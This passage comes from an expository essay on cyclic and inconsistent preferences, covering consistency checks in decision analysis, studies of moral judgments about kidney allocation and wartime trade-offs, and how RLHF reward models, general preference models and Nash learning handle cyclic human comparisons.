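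2. Calculate the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1). This gives 0.054/2 ≈ 0.027.
3. Divide by the average index for matrices filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The consistency ratio is 0.027/0.58 ≈ 0.046.

By convention, analysts accept a matrix with a consistency ratio below 0.1, so they would not query this one. Greco and colleagues report that critics consider the threshold arbitrary. It is generous here, because given the first two answers, the buyer could have rated price anywhere from about 2.2 to 9 times as important as looks and still passed.

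Saaty's method then computes the weights from the matrix. The weights imply that price is 1.6 times as important as speed, speed 2.4 times as important as looks, and price 3.8 times as important as looks. The method has changed all three answers by the same factor, about 1.26. If the analyst returned the matrix instead, the buyer could keep any two answers and change the third:

| Change to the answers | Price | Speed | Looks |
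|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic compromise | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Price against looks, from 3 to 6 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Price against speed, from 2 to 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Speed against looks, from 3 to 1.5 | 55% | 27% | 18% |

Suppose one car is better on price and another is better by the same margin on both speed and looks. The buyer should take the first car if price has more than half the total weight. The automatic compromise selects that car, but if the buyer's mistake was to rate price above speed, the second car is the right choice. No algorithm can identify the mistaken answer from this matrix, because each answer is equally far from what the other two imply.

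Returning the matrix lets the buyer look for the mistake, but the analyst has to be careful about how to ask. A buyer who is told only that their ratio is too high can lower it in several ways, some of which may not correct the mistake. The analyst could instead show the buyer the last three rows of the table and ask which set of weights looks right. To compare revision with automatic adjustment, researchers could show the same people the weights from each method, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they would use for a real decision.

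Greco and colleagues' method starts from the same alternatives. It derives a set of weights from each group of answers that is just large enough to determine them. With three criteria, any two answers are enough. The last three rows of the table show the car buyer's results, and the first car wins in two of them. The number of combinations grows quickly, passing a million with four criteria and four options, so Greco and colleagues draw a random sample and find that about 20,000 draws give reliable estimates. An analyst could use the results to decide when to consult the person again. If the same option wins under nearly every combination, the inconsistency hardly matters and there is little point in asking.

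The consistency ratio can miss a cycle. With three criteria, a cycle on the usual scale has a ratio of at least 0.43, well above the conventional limit of 0.1. But suppose a person compares five criteria and rates A twice as important as B, B twice as important as C, and C twice as important as A. They also rate each of these three twice as important as D and four times as important as E, and D twice as important as E. The ratio is then only about 0.07, because the other seven answers are perfectly consistent with one another. An analyst who follows the convention would accept the matrix and give A, B and C equal weights, although the person never rated any two of them equal. Analysts should look for cycles before they calculate the ratio, and ask the person about any they find.

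## Inconsistent moral judgments

A car buyer whose ratings conflict can resolve the conflict by deciding what they want. Someone who decides which of two patients should get a kidney is judging what ought to happen to other people, and may believe their answer could be wrong however happy they are with it. Findings about lotteries therefore apply only partly to moral judgments. Moral choices can form cycles for the same reasons as other choices, and the same algorithms can remove the cycles. But moral conflicts are often between a verdict on a case and a principle the person accepts, as with the recruiter whose hiring decisions were consistently biased.

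Ties also matter more in moral judgments. An investor who is indifferent between two plans loses nothing if an analyst ranks them arbitrarily. But Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that even when a person is indifferent between two kidney patients, the patients care who gets the kidney. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule could favor the same kind of patient every time, whereas a respondent allowed to report a tie might ask for a coin toss.

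### When a principle meets a case

Reflective equilibrium is a procedure philosophers use to revise their own views when their principles conflict with their judgments about particular cases. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 for rules of reasoning. People give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change, and change a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept. John Rawls applied the idea to justice and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, people start with considered judgments, those made calmly and without a personal stake, and with principles of justice. They then revise each in light of the other until the two fit together.

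Suppose someone believes that a criminal record should not affect who gets a kidney, but keeps choosing patients without a record over patients with one. They could change those verdicts, narrow the principle so that it no longer covers violent crime, or drop it. A model fitted to the verdicts would give criminal records a negative weight. Fitting resembles half of Rawls's procedure because it adjusts the rule to the cases. But the person can't reject a rule that fits their verdicts well, and any verdict the rule doesn't fit counts as noise, even if it is the one they would defend most strongly.

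Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, in which people accepted axioms and then saw their own violations, had the same two-sided structure. However, the axioms concerned only how choices fit together, whereas moral principles also specify which features of a case should count. The usual worry about reflective equilibrium is that people who start from different convictions may end up with different sets of principles that are each coherent. A prejudiced person could reach equilibrium by adjusting their principles to fit the prejudice.

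### Soldiers and civilians

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people's moral choices are consistent with one another. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would bring a faster surrender and save soldiers on both sides. Participants judged 21 scenarios that varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed. Most scenarios allowed a compromise, which 71 percent of participants chose at least once.

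The researchers checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference. By choosing one outcome, a person reveals that it is at least as right as every other outcome on offer. The axiom forbids any chain of choices that makes x at least as right as y when another choice makes y strictly better than x. Two of the scenarios show how a person can break it. The outcomes give civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions:

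| Scenario | Available outcomes |
|---|---|
| 6 million soldiers at risk, 2 saved per civilian killed | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| 7 million soldiers at risk, 3.5 saved per civilian killed | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose someone picks (0, 6) in the first scenario and (2, 0) in the second. The first choice implies that (0, 6) is at least as good as (2, 2), which is better than (2, 0) because it saves 2 million more soldiers. The second implies that (2, 0) is at least as good as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). Together, the choices imply that each chosen outcome is better than the other. This person would kill civilians when each death saves two soldiers but refuse when each saves three and a half.

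Every participant judged a version in which the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. Each also judged one of two variants:

| Version | No violations, everyone | No violations, people who compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group willing | 71% | 59% |
| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 64% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 58% |

At most about 1 percent of simulated participants who answered at random passed. People who always choose the same extreme cannot fail, and 367 participants did so in both of their versions. They inflate the overall pass rates, so the rates for people who compromised are more informative. However, a single slip is often enough to fail the test. When Guzmán and colleagues changed one answer at random in consistent sets of answers from the first version, only 39 percent still passed. If everyone had a coherent ranking and slightly under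 half slipped once, about 29 percent would fail, which is the share that did.

Seventy-eight percent of participants answered differently when the willingness of the soldiers or civilians changed. In a model fitted to the average answers, the weight on civilian lives was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. An analyst who pooled the versions would mistake these responses to a relevant fact for contradictions.

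Guzmán and colleagues attribute the consistency to an unconscious mental system that weighs moral values against each other. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose rival theory holds that emotion competes with reasoning, replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that his theory cannot produce compromises this consistent. The test measures only whether a person's verdicts are consistent with one another, so someone who sacrificed every civilian in all 21 scenarios would pass it, even if they believed that killing civilians is always wrong.

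### The same two patients, ten times

Guzmán and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes, whereas Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated in every session with the layout shuffled. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, where the six pairs appeared twice per session.

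When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time. On pairs that divided people, individuals departed from their own usual answer in 10 to 14 percent of cases according to the tables, or 10 to 18 percent according to the abstract. These rates understate the risk of asking only once. Given how much individuals varied in the second study, a person asked twice about one of its divisive pairs would give different answers roughly one time in five.

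Rushing did not seem to be the reason people changed their answers. In one pair of patients, the first would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years and had none. Answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of features on which the patients differed explained little.

The best predictor of how steady someone's answers were was how similarly they valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and used them to score both patients. Answers to the divisive pairs were steadier when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation is built in, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights. If someone splits their answers evenly between two patients, the model will tend to give those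 patients similar scores. Estimating the weights from only the other pairs would be a cleaner test.

In the second study, people had to confirm each choice or go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time, even on the divisive pairs. Asking people to confirm immediately therefore caught few of the answers that they would change on another day.

None of this shows that anyone's preferences were cyclic, and the six repeated pairs could not have revealed a cycle because they did not form groups of three. A person who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has stable but cyclic preferences, while someone who changes their mind overnight may have a consistent ranking on each day. An analyst can ask again to find out whether an answer is stable, but asking again won't remove a stable cycle.

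Boerstler and colleagues also argue that people changed how they decided from session to session. They trained a separate model on each session of the second study and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time, and models of different people 73.4 percent. Agreement was 88.6 percent for a simulated person who applied a fixed rule without error. A real person who kept to a fixed rule but sometimes made mistakes would also score below 88.6 percent, so the gap may reflect errors as well as changes of rule.

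*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly, so that a model is more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting ones. This should reduce the influence of moods. It will not correct a mistake that someone makes every time, and if someone changes their mind on reflection partway through, averaging will mix their current view with the one they abandoned.

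### How a sensible rule produces a cycle

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, using two of the divisive pairs from the earlier study. Four changed an opinion they had already expressed. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, then used those hours as a sign of quality of life. Two changed their view on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. People revised their opinions without the interviewer having to point out a contradiction, although being asked "why?" may itself suggest that an answer needs changing.

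Half of the participants used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. Some treated having one dependent and having two as the same. Several ignored small differences, and one put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Keswani and colleagues cite such rules as a reason why models that add up weighted features fit people badly. The last rule can also generate a cycle, in the same way as Tversky's gambles. Suppose "close" means within five years:

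| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

The rule selects A over B and B over C, because in each pair the years are close and the first patient has more dependents. It selects C over A, because a difference of eight years is not close. No fixed weights can reproduce these choices, since A beats B only if one dependent is worth more than four years, and C beats A only if two dependents are worth less than eight.

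A fitting algorithm would have to treat at least one of the three answers as an error, although the person applied their rule correctly each time. If the person saw all three patients together, they might decide that small differences in years add up, or that dependents matter more than they had thought. Keswani and colleagues gave each participant only three comparisons, so they could not tell whether anyone's rule produced cycles in practice. They recommend adding short interviews to surveys and using models that combine explicit rules with weights.

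### Fitted models and written rules

The best-known attempt to automate moral choices by fitting came from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used 18.25 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. That is about 14 answers per person. In their model, an outcome x has features such as the number and ages of the victims, and a voter's weights β give it an average score of β·x. Each time the voter compares outcomes, random noise shifts the scores, so the chance of choosing x over y is:

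P(x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 percent when the scores are equal. The researchers then combine the voters' models into one, and the car takes the available option with the highest average score. They prove that this option is an acceptable winner under a wide class of voting rules applied to the combined model.

Every outcome gets a single average score, so the resulting ranking cannot contain cycles, whether from one person's answers or, as in Condorcet's paradox, from combining voters' rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier argument that combining many people's views may cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. It may, but it can also erase a rule with a cut-off that someone would defend. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which tested other voting rules on the Moral Machine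 data, cautions that its results do not show that such models are suitable for automating moral reasoning.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used the same kind of model but let people judge the result. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to other organisations, to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients compared possible recipients in pairs, and an algorithm fitted weights to their answers. The participants then wrote their own scoring rules. Fifteen of them saw both models without labels, along with the cases on which the two disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the fitted model and five their own rules.

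Before choosing, participants had judged 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with complete data, the fitted models matched an average of 83 percent of these answers and the written rules 78 percent. One participant still chose his written rule, although it matched 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model matched 90, because he thought that policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A member of staff, whose written rule favoured poorer areas while her verdicts favoured short journeys, sided with the verdicts because she found them more realistic. Both had completed something like Rawls's procedure but resolved the conflict between rule and verdicts in opposite ways.

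The 10–5 result does not show that analyst repair works better. Thirteen participants had answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their rules, and the algorithm's model was fitted to those newer answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing the rule that size should not matter, and then tried to apply that principle to the new pairs. In such cases the fitted model already reflected the person's own revisions. Participants also saw how often each model agreed with their answers, which may have swayed them.

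### A direct comparison

Neither Lee and colleagues nor the researchers who studied kidney allocation compared people's revised moral judgments with an algorithm's repair of the same judgments. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. Participants say which features of a patient should count, then compare kidney patients in pairs that include many complete groups of three.
2. Without showing participants the results, researchers find the ranking with the fewest reversals and fit a scoring model to it.
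3. A random half of the participants review their cycles and any verdicts that conflict with their stated principles, mixed with placebo revisions. They can change a verdict or a principle, declare a tie, decline to rank or leave everything alone. The other half judge the same pairs again without seeing any conflicts.
4. Researchers fit the same type of scoring model to the revised answers, leaving out pairs that people declined to rank.
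5. A month later, everyone judges new patients. Those who revised also see cases on which their two models disagree, unlabelled and without agreement scores, and say which decision a hospital should follow.

The second group, which does not revise its answers, is included because revision can change people's views as well as uncover them. If the revised model predicts later verdicts better than the repaired one, the review may have persuaded people of something new. In that case, the repaired model should be less accurate for people who revised than for those who did not. If it is equally accurate for both groups and the revised model is more accurate still, revision probably uncovered views that the algorithm had missed.

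The researchers should also vary whether people state their principles before or after judging the cases. The charity worker's rule conflicted with her verdicts, and she might have reached different final answers if she had written the rule last. If the order changes people's final answers, many of them had no single ranking for either method to find.

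## How reward models treat cyclic human comparisons

AI developers fit scores to pairwise choices on a far larger scale than the researchers who studied kidney allocation and food donations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show annotators two answers to a prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and use the records to train a reward model that can score any answer. They then train a chatbot to write answers with high scores. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, it always ranks the answers, even if the annotators' choices formed a cycle.

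### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the chance that a person prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The log odds of preferring x, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores therefore give a 50 percent chance of preferring x, a one-point lead for x gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent.

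A neural network computes a score, r, from the text of the prompt and the answer. For each comparison, training adjusts the network to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite result, 1 − σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), so surprising results change the scores most. If one annotator picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and the scores start out equal, training raises and lowers each score once by the same amount, so the scores don't change.

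Some newer methods, including the popular direct preference optimization, train the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that direct preference optimization keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, so it also forces a ranking.

The Bradley-Terry formula requires more than transitivity. If people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time and B to C 80 percent of the time, the log odds are 1.39 for each pair. The log odds of A over C must then be 2.77, which means people would have to prefer A to C 94 percent of the time. A figure of 85 percent would satisfy any ordinary version of transitivity but not Bradley-Terry. Rawat (2026) also notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the model is stricter than the consistency axioms economists use.

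### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose that annotators compare each pair of three answers equally often. A beats B 80 percent of the time, B beats C 80 percent, and C beats A 60 percent. Fitting finds the scores that make these results most probable. With those scores, each answer's predicted win rates against its two opponents add up to the same total as its observed win rates:

- A: σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2
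- B: σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_B − r_C) = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0
- C: σ(r_C − r_A) + σ(r_C − r_B) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8

Only differences between scores matter, so B's score can be set to 0. The second equation then gives r_C = −r_A, and the first becomes σ(r_A) + σ(2r_A) = 1.2. The solution is r_A ≈ 0.27 and r_C ≈ −0.27.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
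| A over C | 40% | 63% |

The model predicts that A usually beats C, when in fact it usually loses. It also turns two strong preferences into weak ones. This is analyst repair, but it happens even if nobody notices the cycle, because the fitting procedure uses only each answer's total wins. If the cycle were symmetric, with each answer beating the next 80 percent of the time, all three totals would be 1.0 and all three scores would be equal. A developer looking at the scores would conclude that people had no preference among the answers.

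The ranking also depends on how often each pair comes up. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this for a group of annotators whose individually consistent rankings combine into a majority cycle. In the worked example, if annotators compare A with C three times as often as the other pairs, the three scores are equal. If they compare A with C even more often, the fitted ranking becomes C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three majorities. It also contradicts more individual answers than C, A, B does, so the swaps index would never select it. Two developers whose annotators give the same answers could therefore train their chatbots on opposite rankings because they compared some pairs more often than others.

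Even without a cycle, the fitted ranking can be wrong. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), A is the best answer and C the worst, and the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. For instance, A might beat B and C 60 percent of the time each, while B beats C 88 percent of the time. B's average win rate is then 64 percent and A's is 60, so B gets the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares RLHF to a Borda count, a voting method that ranks options by their average performance against all the others.

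Xing attributes such patterns to uneven attention. People may split almost evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that takes effort to find. A Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing proves that developers cannot separate annotators' values from their attention and default habits using comparisons alone, however many they collect. Giving annotators more time, or pointing them to the disputed passage, could supply the missing information.

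### Models that keep the cycle

One alternative, the general preference model, gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, which define an arrow on a flat surface. An answer beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn clockwise from its own. Three answers whose arrows are 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, because each beats the next one clockwise.

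This version cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three, which is a serious flaw if the fourth answer is the only safe or correct one. The losing answers' arrows would all have to lie within the same half-turn, and three arrows in a cycle never do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists help, but that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

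Their own model adds a Bradley-Terry score to the arrows:

log odds of x over y = [r(x) − r(y)] + c(x, y)

The first part is a ranking. The second, c(x, y), comes from the arrows and reverses its sign when x and y change places. The table splits the worked example in this way, using a standard least-squares method that Xing also uses:

| Comparison | Observed log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
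|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.65 | 1.06 |

The log odds around the cycle add up to about 3.18, and the cyclic part is a third of that total. Xing shows that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the data exactly only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero. The scores implied by the ranking part are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. They differ slightly from the earlier 0.27, 0 and −0.27 because least squares and maximum likelihood weigh the misfit differently.

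A trained model may not separate the two parts this cleanly. The separation requires the arrows to average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that they did not in one of their trained models. Some of what looks like a cycle in such a model may therefore be part of the ranking.

### Training a chatbot towards a mixture

A model that records the cycle still doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give. Munos and colleagues proposed a solution in 2024 called Nash learning from human feedback. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes it as a game between two players. Each player chooses how often to give each answer, and a model of human preferences determines who wins. Training aims to find the mixture of answers that does best against the strongest possible opponent.

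In the worked example, let a, b and c be the shares of the three answers in that mixture. No fixed answer can have an advantage over the best mixture, and here each one wins exactly half the time against it:

- A against the mixture: 0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c = 0.5
- B against the mixture: 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.8c = 0.5
- C against the mixture: 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.5c = 0.5

Since the shares add up to 1, the solution is a = 3/7, b = 1/7 and c = 3/7. C appears as often as A, even though C has the lowest Bradley-Terry score and A the highest. C beats A, so a chatbot that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C. B's share is small because the mixture needs B only to counter C, whose lead over A is small.

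In practice, developers add a penalty for moving far from the chatbot's original behaviour. With this penalty, an answer's share is proportional to its original share multiplied by e^(w/β), where w is its win rate against the final mixture and β is the strength of the penalty (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*). If the chatbot originally gave the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the shares are about 48 percent for A, 21 percent for B and 31 percent for C. RLHF with a weak penalty would instead train the chatbot to give A almost every time.

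A user who asks once gets one answer, drawn at random. Averaged over the people whose preferences went into the model, no other answer would beat that draw more than half the time. If the cycle comes from three groups with different rankings, this is a reasonable compromise, although each user might prefer a chatbot that asked about their tastes. If the cycle arose because annotators overlooked a false claim in C, the chatbot will make that claim three times in seven, whereas RLHF would have mostly avoided it. Nash learning doesn't distinguish consistent mistakes from consistent preferences, so analysts still need to find out where a cycle came from.

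Koriyama and Liang argue that preparing for the strongest opponent is pessimistic and may be the wrong goal for a chatbot. Horwitz and colleagues object that the method uses only average win rates, so an answer that half the population loves and half hates can look the same as one that everyone finds acceptable.

### Gains on benchmarks

Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of preference model on the same 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the main task is to pick the best of four answers. The figures are average accuracy, using the better version where they tried two:

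| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Ranking plus cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The combined model beat the better competing model by 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points, but these gains are weak evidence that it captured real cycles. RewardBench 2 covers subjects such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety, where some answers are wrong, and reproducing a human cycle does not raise a model's score. Minor design choices also mattered almost as much, since removing a single feature from the combined model changed its average score by between −1.14 and +0.58 points.

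Huang and colleagues also tested the models on artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The combined model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than the general preference model. It can therefore represent cycles when the data contain them, but the researchers had built these cycles into the data.

The differences were larger among chatbots trained with the preference models. In contests judged by AI models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the chatbot trained with the combined model won 46.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for Bradley-Terry and 42.1 percent for the general preference model. However, that chatbot also used a new training schedule that emphasised the ranking part early on, so the gain cannot be attributed to the cyclic part alone.

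Better data can produce bigger gains, even in a reward model with no cyclic part. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. Annotators checked some of the labels with search engines and other tools, AI models relabelled or filtered many more, and 26 million comparisons remained. One of the resulting reward models, which had 8 billion parameters and used only the Bradley-Terry formula, averaged 79.3 percent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the paper's comparison was almost nine times as large and averaged 73.8 percent. This is analyst repair, since the people who gave the original labels had no part in correcting them.

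How much a cyclic part could add to a reward model depends on how cyclic people's choices are. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part of people's preferences is small, Nash learning gives a result close to what RLHF would produce from each answer's average advantage.

### How often human comparisons form cycles

Researchers who build preference models that allow cycles often support them by citing older studies of choice, such as Tversky's experiments with gambles. The cycles in Tversky's experiments may partly reflect noise, and direct evidence from comparisons of AI answers is scarce. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

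Analysts can detect a cycle in one annotator's preferences only if the dataset includes that person's choices for all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. The design of many datasets rules this out. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators saw only two answers per prompt. The analysts averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. In 22 percent of cases, the annotators disagreed and the rounded average indicated no preference.

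Even a large dataset may reveal little about cycles in human preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most of the source material came from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one that received more votes despite appearing later. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because each answer has only one vote total. The paper also measures cycles in the judgments of three older AI models, at rates from 4.7 percent for GPT-4o to 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those rates do not measure cycles in human judgments.

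The best evidence from AI comparisons concerns pooled votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds, compared with 84 percent in the worked example. If votes varied only randomly around a perfect ranking, the cyclic part would average 2.5 percent and would reach 4.2 percent in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

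The Arena votes therefore show a real but small departure from a single ranking. After Xing allows for noise, a single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a coin toss. The votes do not show that any visitor had cyclic preferences, because they combine different people and different prompts. One pair of models may have been compared mostly on coding questions and another on poetry. Xing accepts that pooling alone could produce the pattern.

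*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) asked people which of two documents better answered a search query. After pooling, 96 percent of the sets of three documents with no ties were transitive, where random choices would give 75 percent. The paper cites an earlier study that found at least 98 percent of such sets were transitive when they came from a single judge. But when A tied with B and B tied with C in the pooled judgments, A tied with C only about a third of the time, as one would expect if small differences add up.

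Chatbot answers are probably harder to compare than documents. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. As in the calculation for the Cornell students, slips on one choice in five would be enough to explain that figure. If someone with a perfect ranking of three answers made such slips independently, they would still produce a cycle in 16 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A cycle rate of 16 percent would therefore not be evidence of cyclic preferences. To interpret a cycle rate, researchers need to know how often the same people change their answers to a repeated question.

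Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. In PRISM, which does contain repeats, people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The same person's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ratings given in one sitting cannot form a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order, but people this inconsistent would produce cycles when choosing between pairs of answers.

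Developers who compare many answers will probably find at least one majority cycle among them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can agree with every majority only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that, under its assumptions about how people's rankings vary, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This is compatible with the low cycle rates among documents, because a hundred answers contain 161,700 sets of three, and even one cycle per ten thousand sets would give about 16 cycles.

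### Returning conflicts to annotators

Developers could show annotators their own cycles before training a reward model. *EditScore* (2025), which trains reward models for image editing, comes close to this approach. Two annotators discussed five edited images and agreed on a ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if they ranked image 3 first, images 1 and 2 tied for second, and images 4 and 5 tied for last, the researchers recorded the eight preferences between levels and left out the two ties. This method produced 3,072 preferences and ruled out cycles. But the annotators never chose between pairs on their own, so the project's data don't show how many cycles the discussion prevented or whether it improved the rankings.

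Asking annotators to revise their answers makes most sense when a slip or an overlooked error caused the cycle. It also compares well with removing inconsistent annotators from the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent annotators had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts. However, someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have kept strict annotators rather than careful ones. Asking the inconsistent annotators to review their ratings would help show which explanation is right.

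Asking annotators to revise cyclic answers is expensive, mostly because detecting a cycle requires overlapping comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, a developer can cover 300,000 prompts once each or 100,000 prompts three times each. If 4 percent of the three-comparison sets contained cycles, annotators would have to review 12,000 answers, only 4 percent more work. At 16 percent, they would review 48,000. Covering two-thirds fewer prompts matters much more, because a reward model has to work on prompts outside its training data.

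Developers could limit the cost by checking only a sample. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for cycles within a single session, which avoids paying for a second. This works only if annotators apply the same criteria throughout, because changing criteria can also produce cycles.

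The benefit of correcting labels may also be hard to detect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained small reward models on data with deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so correcting a similar number of real mistakes might barely change it. The choice of labels made a large difference, though. Reversing the 30 percent of labels where the two answers had the closest scores flipped 40 percent of one model's preferences, compared with 23 percent for the clearest 30 percent. Close comparisons are therefore the most important to get right, and they are also where an annotator is most likely to want to declare a tie.

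Demand effects are another concern, and Wu's experiment with 50 annotators shows how strong they could be. After some choices, he asked people to explain why they had preferred an answer but showed them the one they had rejected. They failed to object in 91 percent of 200 such trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch afterwards, so silence did not always mean they had missed it. Annotators who see a list of "your answers" may likewise defend them because of the label. It would be safer to ask for a fresh ranking before revealing the earlier choices, and to mix in some consistent sets as placebo revisions.

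Revision cannot resolve a disagreement between annotators, but it can help identify one. Once each annotator has settled the conflicts in their own choices on a prompt, any cycle that remains in the pooled choices must come from differences between annotators. EditScore's discussions lose this information because, when two annotators agree on a ranking, nobody can tell afterwards whether one of them noticed a mistake or gave way.

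Developers could instead fit several rankings to the pooled data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for the choices of AI models, and recovers consistent orderings from data that look cyclic. Pairwise comparisons alone, the usual data from human annotators, may not be enough. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying groups of annotators with different preferences requires rankings of at least three answers. A developer who collected such rankings could train a separate reward model for each group, but would still need a voting rule if the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer.
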